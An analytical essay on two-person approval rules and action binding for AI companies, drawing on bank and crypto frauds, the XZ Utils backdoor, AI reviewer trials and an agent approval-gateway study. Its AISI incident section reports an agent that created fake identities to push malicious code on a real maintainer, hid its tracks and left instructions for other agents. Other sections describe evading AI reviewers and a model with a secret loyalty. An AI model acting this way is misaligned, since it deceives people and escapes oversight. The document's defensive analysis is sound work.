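The bank needed credentials that are harder to share than a password, and a rule that nobody could hold both the maker's and the checker's. A stricter identity check at enrolment would have made no difference, because the two employees were real.

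The bank also needed a check that did not depend on the branch's own approvals. Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018) describes a 162-page internal report, seen by Reuters, in which investigators found failings by 54 officials. The branch was supposed to compare its SWIFT messages with the main ledger every day, and the investigators concluded that this alone would have exposed the fraud at the start. Shetty was supposed to need a senior colleague's approval for anything above 2.5 million rupees, but somebody had given him unlimited powers. The eight guarantees in the first complaint averaged about 350 million rupees, or 140 times that limit.

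India's central bank had warned about a similar fraud in August 2016. As Gujarathi recounts, it advised banks to consider linking SWIFT to their ledgers and to define large transactions that would need a third level of authorisation. Punjab National Bank put off the link until a planned software upgrade. It later assured the central bank, falsely, that staff could send no financial message without a ledger entry. (Gujarathi discharged one of the bank's executive directors from the case, finding no evidence that he had taken part or acted dishonestly.)

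Rotation would have helped too, because a borrowed password is most useful to someone who stays near its owner and handles the follow-up work himself. The bank's policy limited officers to three years in one office, but Shetty stayed for seven despite three transfer orders. The Wire's *RBI Spotted a Bunch of Leaky Holes at PNB* describes a central bank inspection report that criticised the internal auditors for not remarking on this failure to rotate staff, as their own policy required. The scheme collapsed less than eight months after Shetty retired, when Modi's firms asked for new guarantees and the branch demanded cash as security.

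After the disclosure, the bank required three different officers to create, verify and authorise each SWIFT message. That is a weak remedy on its own, because a manager who can collect two passwords can probably collect three. The Quint describes a better remedy from the same month, in which a new unit outside the branches had to check most messages against the ledger before authorising them again. A dishonest manager would then also need to control somebody in another office or falsify the ledger.

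### A permission that nobody cancelled

Ronin is a blockchain, a ledger that several parties maintain together, for the video game Axie Infinity. Its "bridge" held cryptocurrency that users had moved from Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Nine computers called validators controlled the bridge. Each had its own signing key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four validators, and a separate organisation called Axie DAO ran another. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that in November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help it distribute free transactions. Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

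On 23 March 2022, an attacker used this permission to steal 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) puts the theft at about $600 million. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the attacker had first tricked a Sky Mavis employee and used the access this gave them to reach the company's four validators. The attacker then used the old permission to get the fifth signature. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea.

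The number of parties that had to agree to a withdrawal is the smallest number that could together produce enough signatures to reach the threshold. In the table, the five validators that did not belong to Sky Mavis are assumed to have been run by five different parties.

| Arrangement | Signatures needed | Signatures Sky Mavis can produce | Fewest parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate parties | 5 | 1 | 5 |
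| Sky Mavis runs four validators | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Sky Mavis can also sign for Axie DAO | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Threshold raised, permission still open | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Threshold raised, permission withdrawn | 8 | 4 | 5 |

Sky Mavis needed only one other party's approval before November 2021, and none afterwards, although the rule of five validators out of nine appeared to require five separate parties. An intruder who took over the company's systems could therefore meet the requirement without anyone else.

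Sky Mavis discovered the theft only on 29 March, after a user reported being unable to withdraw funds, and then raised the threshold from five validators to eight. It had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. With eight of nine required, withdrawals stop if two validators are unavailable. The company also planned to expand to 21 validators and eventually to more than 100, but new validators add protection only if other parties control them.

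An expiry date on the permission would have prevented this theft, but it would not have protected the bridge in November, when Sky Mavis was using the permission as intended and could already produce all five signatures. The permission also appears to have been far too broad, since it was granted as a favour involving free transactions but also authorised withdrawals.

The most useful check would have been to attribute each signature to everyone who could cause it. Axie DAO's signature would have counted as Sky Mavis's from the day Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign for it, and the bridge would have needed another party's agreement. An approval system can apply this rule by listing, for each approver's credential, the people and agents who can make it sign. Suppose Ben lets Ana's agent approve small configuration changes on his behalf during a busy month. While that permission lasts,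 an approval under his name should not count towards the total for anything Ana requests.

### Invented supporters in the XZ Utils affair

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. One unpaid volunteer had maintained it for years. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. The following year, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that the maintainer was too slow, and some urged him to hand over authority. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing official releases.

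Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why logins on a test machine had become slightly slow. He disclosed it on 29 March 2024, before it had reached most systems in everyday use.

The accounts that had pressed for a new maintainer had little history elsewhere and soon fell silent. Many people who studied the affair concluded that whoever was behind Jia Tan also controlled these accounts. The accounts' behavior makes this a reasonable inference but doesn't prove it, and some of the complaints could have come from impatient users.

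None of these accounts could approve code changes. If they were sock puppets, they acted earlier, by helping a stranger gain approval rights. The maintainer may have thought several users wanted a change when only one person or group did.

Verifying that Jia Tan was a distinct person might have achieved little, since a real person with a genuine passport can also plant a backdoor. Checking whether each complaining account belonged to a different person would have revealed more, but few open-source projects would demand proof of identity from people who only write to a mailing list. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release would have been more practical, but the project had only one established maintainer, and the obvious candidate for second was Jia Tan. A project in that position needs an outside reviewer, perhaps from a company that depends on its software.

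### An agent that created its own supporters

In July 2026, an AI agent used invented people in a similar way without being told to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on cybersecurity challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

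AISI was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to reach a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet targeting real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI recorded none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

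These percentages are a poor guide to how often a new agent would behave this way, because the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained effort and the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. An invented identity can therefore pass from one session to another, so counting sessions is no more reliable than counting accounts for working out how many people are involved.

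The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' usual filters against dangerous cyber activity. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary of the technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But AISI observed similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

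AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the agents did not break out of their isolated test machines. It had seen only a small number of events under specific conditions and couldn't yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It also wasn't certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and the evidence it had analysed by then was mixed.

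The incident lasted at most four days, from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical report as quoted by Willison (2026). The XZ Utils campaign took more than two years, though Jia Tan spent much of that time earning trust through real work. But an agent can now easily invent several supporters and write their messages, and it can do so on its own initiative.

At an AI company, Ana might ask an agent to get her change approved by Friday without intending anything improper. If the agent has access to a spare account or can create one, it may use that account to approve the change, and Ana may never find out. The approval would still come from a sock puppet, because her agent controls the account. So the company can't rely on its staff's honesty to prevent sock-puppet approvals. It has to prevent agents from creating approver accounts or obtaining other people's credentials.

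A delegation check could have helped at AISI. If the agent could have acted online only through accounts AISI had registered for it, the maintainer could have seen that the proposal and all the messages supporting it came from one organisation's test. An agent with open internet access can ignore such a requirement, so AISI would have had to enforce it at the network level. AISI now plans to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block actions outside the task during a test.

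### When the puppets have no vote

The agent's fake identities had no approval rights, so the code still needed a real maintainer's approval. The agent tried to get it by making the maintainer believe that other people supported the change. Counting approvers correctly doesn't prevent an agent from misleading a real approver in this way.

Invented supporters can be persuasive because their recommendations look independent. Suppose an ordinary user recommends a good change 80% of the time and a harmful one 40% of the time. Each recommendation then doubles the odds that the change is good, and three independent ones multiply the odds by eight. If the requester wrote all three and would have done so whatever the change contained, they should not alter the odds. A maintainer who thinks they came from three separate users will be far too confident that the change is good.

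AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because it depended on human vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. In one case, a member of the public suspected that some code was malicious and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. Testing suspicious code this way gives a maintainer evidence that supporters' endorsements can't provide, however many there are.

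Unlike a public project, which has to accept comments from strangers, a company could trace each comment on its approval page to the person behind it, using the same records that identify the requester. If Ana started four agent sessions that each reviewed her change favourably, Ben should see the four reviews grouped under her name as the requester, so that he doesn't mistake them for the views of four colleagues. He may still learn something useful from them. Messages that reach him by email or chat should be traced and grouped the same way. If the company can't trace a message, he should give no weight to how many people seem to agree with it.

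## Whether an AI agent can be the second approver

A company can openly decide to count an AI reviewer's approval as one of the two required, and GitHub has offered its customers that choice since September 2026. The argument for doing so is that human reviewers have more to read than they can manage and so approve almost everything, while automated reviewers catch more of the dangerous requests. Replacing an overloaded human with an agent should therefore make the rule safer.

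### Overload and high approval rates

Much of the evidence that human reviewers are overloaded comes from companies that sell AI reviewers. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that use of Copilot's code reviewer has grown tenfold since its launch, to more than one in five code reviews on the site. This growth suggests that people can't keep up, though some teams may use Copilot because it is quick. Overload is plausible for reviewers of ordinary code, but much less so for reviewers of a frontier model's reward settings, where a company might have only a few changes a month to approve.

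Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in ordinary use, users approved 97% of the prompts asking them to confirm a command from Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

Reviewers should be judged by the share of dangerous requests they stop. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve those. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of the company's own traffic.

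### A trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's on the same dangerous commands. In auto mode, a separate model judges each command.

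| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so a person clicking through prompts added very little to the automated check.

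Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved commands by hand and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the trial because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

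OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections it can use, and it needs permission to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent answers these requests. In this mode, Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewing agent, which refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

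Trębacz and colleagues also tested Auto-review on artificial cases, because real traffic contains few disasters. It refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its task, and 99.3% of those in which text planted by an attacker had hijacked the agent to run code, steal secrets or upload data. They didn't test people on the same cases, so the results don't show whether Auto-review does better than a human.

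When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

### Protecting the user or the company

These results make a good case for letting software answer a user's own confirmation prompts. If an automated check replaces Ana in confirming her own agent's commands, the change doesn't weaken a two-person rule, because no second person was involved before either.

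They are much weaker evidence for replacing Ben, who is a colleague reviewing one proposed change rather than a tester interrupted dozens of times a day. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Someone may reject a plan simply because they want something else, but the gap suggests that people examine a few substantial decisions more carefully than a stream of small ones.

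The automated checks also count the user's instructions in an action's favour, which Ben should not do. Auto mode uses the user's messages to determine what they authorised, and Auto-review approves some risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them. If Ana tells her agent to triple a reward weight, her instruction therefore supports approving the change. That is sensible in a tool that protects Ana from her agent, but a two-person rule has to protect the company from Ana as well. Auto mode refuses some actions whatever the user wants, such as sending secrets outside the company, but Ana can still switch it off or run the command herself.

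Neither company recommends relying on these checks alone. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and warn against treating it as protection from a model that hides its intentions.

### GitHub's counted approval

Once an administrator turns on GitHub's new setting, Copilot's approval counts towards the required number of approvals just as a teammate's does. According to GitHub, enterprises, organisations and individual repositories can each control the setting, and a repository's administrators can limit it to certain file paths. If anyone adds new commits after Copilot approves, its approval lapses. The feature was in public preview when GitHub announced it.

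The obvious worry is that Copilot will approve changes written by its own cloud agent. Shortly before introducing counted approvals, GitHub extended full automatic reviews to that agent's pull requests. GitHub requires approval from "another reviewer" besides the requester, but it doesn't say that this reviewer must be human. Its documentation on counted approvals makes no exception for changes that Copilot wrote, but it doesn't explicitly confirm that approvals of those changes count, so a company should check this on a test repository.

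If Copilot's approvals do count, Ana can ask Copilot for a change in a repository that requires one approval, and Copilot can supply that approval without a second human being involved. If the repository requires two approvals, one colleague has to agree instead of two.

At least one other vendor, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, seems comfortable with this arrangement. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a post on Cursor's forum, Reid_Greer complained that Cursor's approval agent was refusing to approve changes written by its cloud agent. People who appear to be Cursor staff treated the refusal as a fault in their replies, and later asked whether clean changes from the cloud agent were now being approved automatically.

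Copilot's reviewer also takes its instructions from the branch with the proposed change. GitHub designed it this way so that people can test new instructions before merging them. But it also lets Ana edit the reviewer's instructions and the reward weight in the same change, perhaps adding a line that describes changes to such weights as routine tuning. The company should exclude both the instruction files and the reward settings from the paths that Copilot may approve.

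She can also ask more than once. GitHub's post *More agents, fewer blind spots*, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, uses the example of a reviewer with a 60% chance of flagging a particular bug. It may catch the bug on one pass and miss it on the next. If reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of n reviews finds the bug is

1 − (1 − 0.6)ⁿ

This gives 84% for two reviews and 94% for three, which is a good reason to run several if any one of them can block the change. But if one favourable review is enough and Ana can keep asking, extra reviews help her get a bad change approved. The change has a 40% chance of getting through on the first attempt and a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) within three.

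Ana can also practise in private, because GitHub lets developers ask Copilot to review uncommitted changes in their code editor. This reviewer may not behave exactly like the one that approves pull requests, but it would give her a good idea of what passes. Ben, by contrast, would start asking questions if she showed him 20 versions of a suspicious change.

### Reviewers that miss the same things

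Adding a second reviewer catches more errors only if the two miss different things. Let m₁ and m₂ be the chances that each reviewer misses a bad change, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, their misses are independent. The chance that both miss it is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad changes, and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16r. If the reviewers are independent (r = 0), both miss 4% of bad changes. With r = 0.5 they both miss 12%, three times as many. With r = 1 they miss the same 20%, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first one missed.

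Two sessions of one model have the same training, so their misses are likely to overlap. In GitHub's experiments, the benefit of running the same reviewer again started to diminish after the third run, and some bugs remained difficult for a given model however many times it ran. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) presents a benchmark built from representative pull requests, which GitHub used to measure the effect of mixing models. At $3 per pull request, repeated runs of one model caught at most 61.3% of critical bugs. Combining an OpenAI model with an Anthropic model raised that to 66.2%, which still left about a third of the critical bugs undetected.

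GitHub's results from live use support the same conclusion. Its middle tier, which runs three reviewers on one model, found an estimated 61% of real issues, and its most expensive tier, which runs eight reviewers on three models, found 67%. If reviewers missed issues independently, eight reviewers as good as those three would find 1 − 0.39^(8/3), or about 92%. The comparison is rough, because GitHub tested the tiers on different traffic and a final step discards some findings, but the gap is large enough that shared blind spots probably explain part of it.

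The figures from Anthropic's trial give a correlation of only about 0.09 between the testers' misses and auto mode's. People and models apparently overlooked different things, but the testers overlooked so much that this difference hardly helped. An attentive colleague could be far more useful. If Ben caught 80% of dangerous commands and his misses had the same weak correlation with auto mode's, the two together would miss about 3%, compared with 11% for auto mode alone.

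Correlation is a bigger problem when the requester is dishonest, because Ana can search for the reviewing model's blind spots, while an honest mistake falls into one by chance. Once one session approves her change, she has a good chance of getting it past the others.

### What better accuracy cannot fix

Even if future AI reviewers miss almost nothing, it would still be wrong to count one as a second person, because a reviewer's accuracy doesn't change how many people have agreed.

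An agent that Ana directs still counts as Ana, however good its judgement. An AI reviewer that the security team runs, under instructions Ana can't edit, is an obstacle to her. But nobody on the security team has seen her change, because they set a policy in advance and software applied it. If the company counts that reviewer's approval as one of its two, only one person besides Ana has agreed to the change. The reviewer's instructions would also need as much protection as the approval rule.

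An agent also can't answer for its decision. The company could make a named employee answerable for every approval the agent gives, which would encourage that employee to configure the agent carefully. But an employee who will answer for a particular change to a frontier model's training should review that change first, which makes the employee the approver.

AI companies have a further reason for caution, because a company would probably use its own model to review changes to the training of that model's successor. If the current model already had a secret loyalty, it might approve changes that passed the loyalty on and object to changes that removed it. A reviewer from another company would avoid this but would have to see some of the company's most closely guarded work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the think tank RAND and the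 security company Irregular, draws on interviews with AI and security leaders. Its ten most cost-effective priorities include modelling how advanced AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them. That modelling should cover approval systems that rely on an AI reviewer.

### An experiment in separating agents' duties

One way to keep an agent from approving its own actions is to take the decision away from all models. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system with four roles. A planner proposes an action; a gate allows it, refuses it or asks a human; an executor carries out what the gate allows; and an auditor checks the records later. The gate is an ordinary program that follows 17 written rules, so an agent can't persuade it to allow an action.

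Jing built 313 test cases and ran them against eight versions of the system. The cases included 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous command, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual way. The rest involved tampering after approval or deliberately broken components. The main measure was how many disguised commands got through, out of the 117 that could run.

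| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No control | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The large difference made by the last step came entirely from the sandbox, an old technique that involves no approval. The safest version also refused six of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%). That version's 7.7% came partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks on the real sandbox, 7.6% took effect, but they were not the same attacks that succeeded in the simulation.

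Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before anything dangerous and had them judge 150 cases five times each. They let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. In the main figures, Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. The models would look better with a human available to answer, but the assumption is right for a company that lets agents approve each other's work. The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, which would help a requester who keeps asking.

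The experiment supports enforcing a rule outside the agent that must obey it. It does not show that an AI reviewer can be a second approver, because the gate was not an AI and Jing left out collusion between agents. Jing cites an industry analysis for the claim that separation of duties breaks down when agents can approve requests by routing them through one another. Jing also treats the agent as the attacker and assumes that it can't alter the rules. If Ana maintained the 17 rules herself, one person would be behind all four of the system's separate roles.

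### Letting agents object without letting them approve

An AI agent can help guard against both mistakes and dishonesty, but it can't be the second approver. The company could require Ben and Carla to approve Ana's change, and add an AI review that can hold the change up but doesn't count as one of the two approvals. Ana can't dismiss a serious objection from the AI reviewer herself, and Ben or Carla has to answer it in writing before the change goes ahead.

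Suppose Ana means to set a reward weight to 3 and types 30. The AI reviewer may notice the mistake even if both colleagues are tired. If she sets it to 30 on purpose and has found wording that gets past the reviewer, she still has to get past two people. Under this arrangement, if the system keeps earlier objections when she resubmits, repeated reviews also work in the company's favour again, because she has to get through every one without an objection.

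Its weak point is that Ben may defer to the agent. Every Copilot review on GitHub now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, even where Copilot's approval doesn't count. If Ben approves a change just because Copilot rated it ready, the log will show a human approval for a decision the agent made in practice. He will miss whatever Copilot missed, and his review will do little to deter a dishonest requester.

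The company could have Ben record his own view before he sees the agent's verdict, then show him the agent's specific findings, which he can check, and let him change his mind. It should also measure whether he is paying attention. It could model this test on Anthropic's trial by occasionally submitting a harmless imitation of a bad change and seeing who approves it. If Ben and Carla caught only 13.6% of these imitations, the company would need to change how they review, and adding a third approver who works the same way would be a poor substitute.

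False alarms are a smaller problem. In GitHub's most thorough tier, about a quarter of the findings were not real issues, and a typical review contained about two findings. Stopping ordinary work for every finding would soon annoy people, so only critical findings should block a change. Reviews cost a median of $7.90 and take a median of 12 minutes, both trivial for changes to a frontier model's training.

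Agents can also free people to focus on the changes that matter most. If a mistake in documentation or test code would be easy to reverse, the company can reasonably let an AI reviewer approve those changes alone, accepting that no second person has seen them. GitHub's file-path setting makes this easy to arrange, but a file's path is only a rough guide to what a change does. Ana could leave the reward file untouched and edit a helper program elsewhere so that it multiplies every weight by three when training starts. Human approval should therefore cover every file that the training run loads, and an AI reviewer could help by tracing which files those are.

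## Binding every approval to the same exact action

Suppose Ana's agent submits a change that doubles the weight on brevity in run 17, and Ben approves it on Monday. On Tuesday the agent adds a file of new training examples to the same request, and Carla approves that version. The log shows that two people approved "the training change", but only Carla approved the version that will run.

Action binding ties an approval to one exact action so that the approval cannot authorise anything else. For Ben's and Carla's approvals to count together, both must see and sign the same action, and that action must be the one that runs.

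### A fingerprint for an action

An approval system can identify an action by its cryptographic hash, the same kind of fingerprint that WebAuthn uses at login. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file or message of any length into 256 bits, and cryptographers assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

To get a fingerprint for Ana's change, the approval system needs a complete record of it. The record might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

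```
action:         set weight "brevity" from 1 to 2
run:            17
configuration:  sha256:4e1d...
dataset:        sha256:b70a...
code version:   sha256:c358...
```

The last three lines are hashes of the files' contents. For the dataset, the system can hash every file, list the names and hashes, and hash the list. It then hashes the whole record to get the action hash, which Ben and Carla sign. If anyone alters a single training example, the dataset's hash changes, and so does the action hash, so the earlier approvals no longer match.

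A name such as "latest preference data" would not tie the approval to specific data, because somebody can put different data under the same name after Ben has signed. The approval also has to specify the code version, because a change to a helper program can alter the weights even when the configuration stays the same.

The wording of the action also matters. If the record said "double the weight" and the software ran it twice, the weight would go from 1 to 4, whereas running "set the weight from 1 to 2" twice would leave it at 2.

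Two programs can write the same record differently, for instance with the fields in another order, and then get different hashes. Schrock's draft on approval records therefore converts each action to a standard form, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, before hashing it. Decimal numbers are a common cause of mismatches, and reward weights are often decimals. Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents writes decimals in Python's own style, and Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found in *Approve What, Exactly?* that three of five sample numbers would hash differently in a checker written in another language. Such a mismatch blocks a valid approval but doesn't let a false one through.

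### Approvals that survive a change

Many tools for building agents don't bind approvals this tightly. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three executed only what the approver had approved. A fourth resisted changes made through its normal interface, but not changes made by someone who could write to its database. In the other four, another party could change the action between approval and execution. LangGraph and Agno, for example, save the agent's pending action while they wait for a person and run whatever the saved copy contains when the approval arrives.

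Five mechanisms would also run an approved action again if someone restored the agent to an earlier state. The system therefore needs to record which approvals have been used, and keep that record outside the agent's control.

Both faults are easy to fix. The approval system keeps its own copy of the action, executes that copy once, and ignores any later version the agent sends.

### Three signers at Bybit

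Binding each approval to the same exact action was not enough to protect Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Bybit kept ether in a cold wallet, which stays offline except when moving funds. At least three people had to sign each transaction through Safe{Wallet}, a web application made by another company, Safe.

On 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive and two colleagues had to approve what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. No single person at Bybit could make such a transfer, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report. Half an hour after the chief executive approved it, the finance chief phoned him to say the ether was gone.

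Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, put the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. The hack was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

Investigators agree that the attackers got in through Safe. Safe, working with the security firm Mandiant, found that the attackers had compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked session tokens for Safe's Amazon cloud account, which let them bypass its multi-factor login, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Two other security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, traced the theft to a Safe developer's machine, DL News reported. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a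 group of eleven governments that tracks breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea, said in October 2025 that the hackers had probably posed as recruiters and sent the developer malicious code as a job test.

The attackers then added code to Safe's web page. Rivas and colleagues recovered it and described what it did in a signer's browser.

1. It checked whether the page was handling Bybit's wallet. For other customers the page worked normally.
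2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer meant to approve.
3. It replaced the transfer with a different transaction and sent that to the signer's wallet for signature.
4. When the signature came back, it restored the original transfer on the page and attached the signature to it.

The next signer would therefore see the routine transfer awaiting approval, although the attached signature was for a different transaction. Rivas and colleagues inferred this from the code, because Safe's service no longer returns Bybit's records. Safe's server apparently accepted the mismatch. It now rejects proposals whose hash and signature don't match the transaction.

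Bybit's wallet was a small program that passed the instructions it received to a second program, whose address it kept in storage. The substituted transaction replaced that address with the address of a program the attackers had written. It moved no money itself, but it gave the attackers control of the wallet, which they could then empty without any more signatures.

Real executives signed the Bybit transaction, unlike in the Ronin theft, where the attacker produced the signatures. Before running the transaction, the wallet checked that the signatures matched it, and they did. But the action the executives signed, which the wallet then executed, differed from the one shown on the screen.

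A careful signer might have noticed a warning sign if his hardware wallet displayed the fields of the transaction. Some wallets can't, so the owner has to sign without seeing them. Rivas and colleagues did not establish which kind the signers used. Even on a wallet that showed the fields, most of the content was a long string of code that imitated an ordinary transfer of zero tokens. The main warning sign was the field for the type of operation, which read 1 instead of the usual 0, but Bybit had legitimately signed a similar transaction five weeks earlier. Rivas and colleagues fault the signers for trusting the web page, but they also think people are so likely to sign blind that a company should plan for it.

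More signers would probably not have helped if they all relied on the same page. In July 2024, thieves took about $230 million from WazirX, an Indian exchange whose wallet needed four signatures, three from WazirX and one from an outside custody company. According to MSMT, investigators found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three WazirX devices. Security researchers suspect that attackers altered the requests on their way to the signers, so that a supposed token transfer changed the wallet's program.

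Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit should have used a wallet program that could make only simple transfers, because its devices could then have described each one in plain words. The same reasoning applies to model training. An approval system that accepts only a few kinds of action, such as changing a named weight from one value to another, can describe each action in a sentence. If the system accepts any script Ana's agent writes, the hash will identify the script, but Ben may still have no idea what it does.

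### Showing approvers the real action

Trusted rendering means that software outside the requester's control uses the action that will run to generate the description an approver sees. However, AI agents often write their own approval requests.

Kodathala and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and omits it from its description of the email. They showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when shown only the agent's description and refused it when shown a card generated from the email itself.

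To test this defence more widely, they built a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up), which handles a request as follows.

1. The agent sends its proposed action to a gateway, a separate server that it cannot control.
2. The gateway stores the action, converts it to a standard form and hashes it.
3. The gateway generates a card from the stored action and shows it on the approver's phone, without passing it through the agent.
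4. The approver's phone signs a challenge that includes the action hash, using WebAuthn.
5. The gateway executes the stored action once. If the agent sends different details at this stage, the gateway refuses them.

The card lists every recipient in its title. It also shows invisible characters, so an agent can't use them to push the harmful part of a command off the screen. It puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted.

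| Test | Weaker design | ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes the action after approval: attacks that succeed | 100%, when the approval names no exact action | 0% |
| Agent lies about the action: attacks that succeed | 54%, when the agent writes the card | 3% |
| Language models as approvers: attacks refused | 30%, from the agent's description | 98% |
| The same models: harmless requests refused | 0%, from the agent's description | 16% |
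| Agent floods the approver with requests: attacks that succeed | 100%, with no limit on requests | 45% to 60% |

No human approver took part in any of these tests. The 3% comes from a simulated approver that compared the whole card with the user's task and never missed a difference, which no person would manage. The attacks in that 3% were all actions that the system's policy allowed without asking anyone. When the simulated approver believed whatever the agent wrote, ASU did no better than the agent's own card, at 54%. Kodathala and colleagues then removed the agent's explanation, and the figure fell to 5%. The explanation did not sway real language models in this way, but it might sway Ben. For reward settings, it seems wise to leave out the explanation or show it only after he has read the card.

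Most refusals of harmless requests occurred because the models objected to dummy text that the test's cards contained in place of real reports. Excluding those cases, the models refused about 2% of harmless requests.

The experiments do not test the value of having Ben approve on a separate phone. The phone is meant to guard against an attacker who controls the display on the agent's machine, and none of the tests involved such an attacker. A trusted card on that machine did as well as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason, but these results do not show that a second device is unnecessary.

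Kodathala and colleagues also checked ASU's design with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property or finds an attack. Tamarin proved that the gateway executes only actions the approver approved, under three assumptions: the approver decides from the card and not from the agent's text, only the phone's owner can enrol the first key, and the page that shows the card is honest. When any one of these assumptions was removed, Tamarin found an attack.

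The third assumption failed at Bybit, where Safe's page both displayed the transaction and requested the signature. ASU's gateway also does both, so someone who took it over could deceive approvers in the same way. An AI company could make this harder by running two separate programs, one for Ben and one for Carla. Each would work out the description and the hash from the stored change, so an attacker would have to take over both programs to deceive both approvers.

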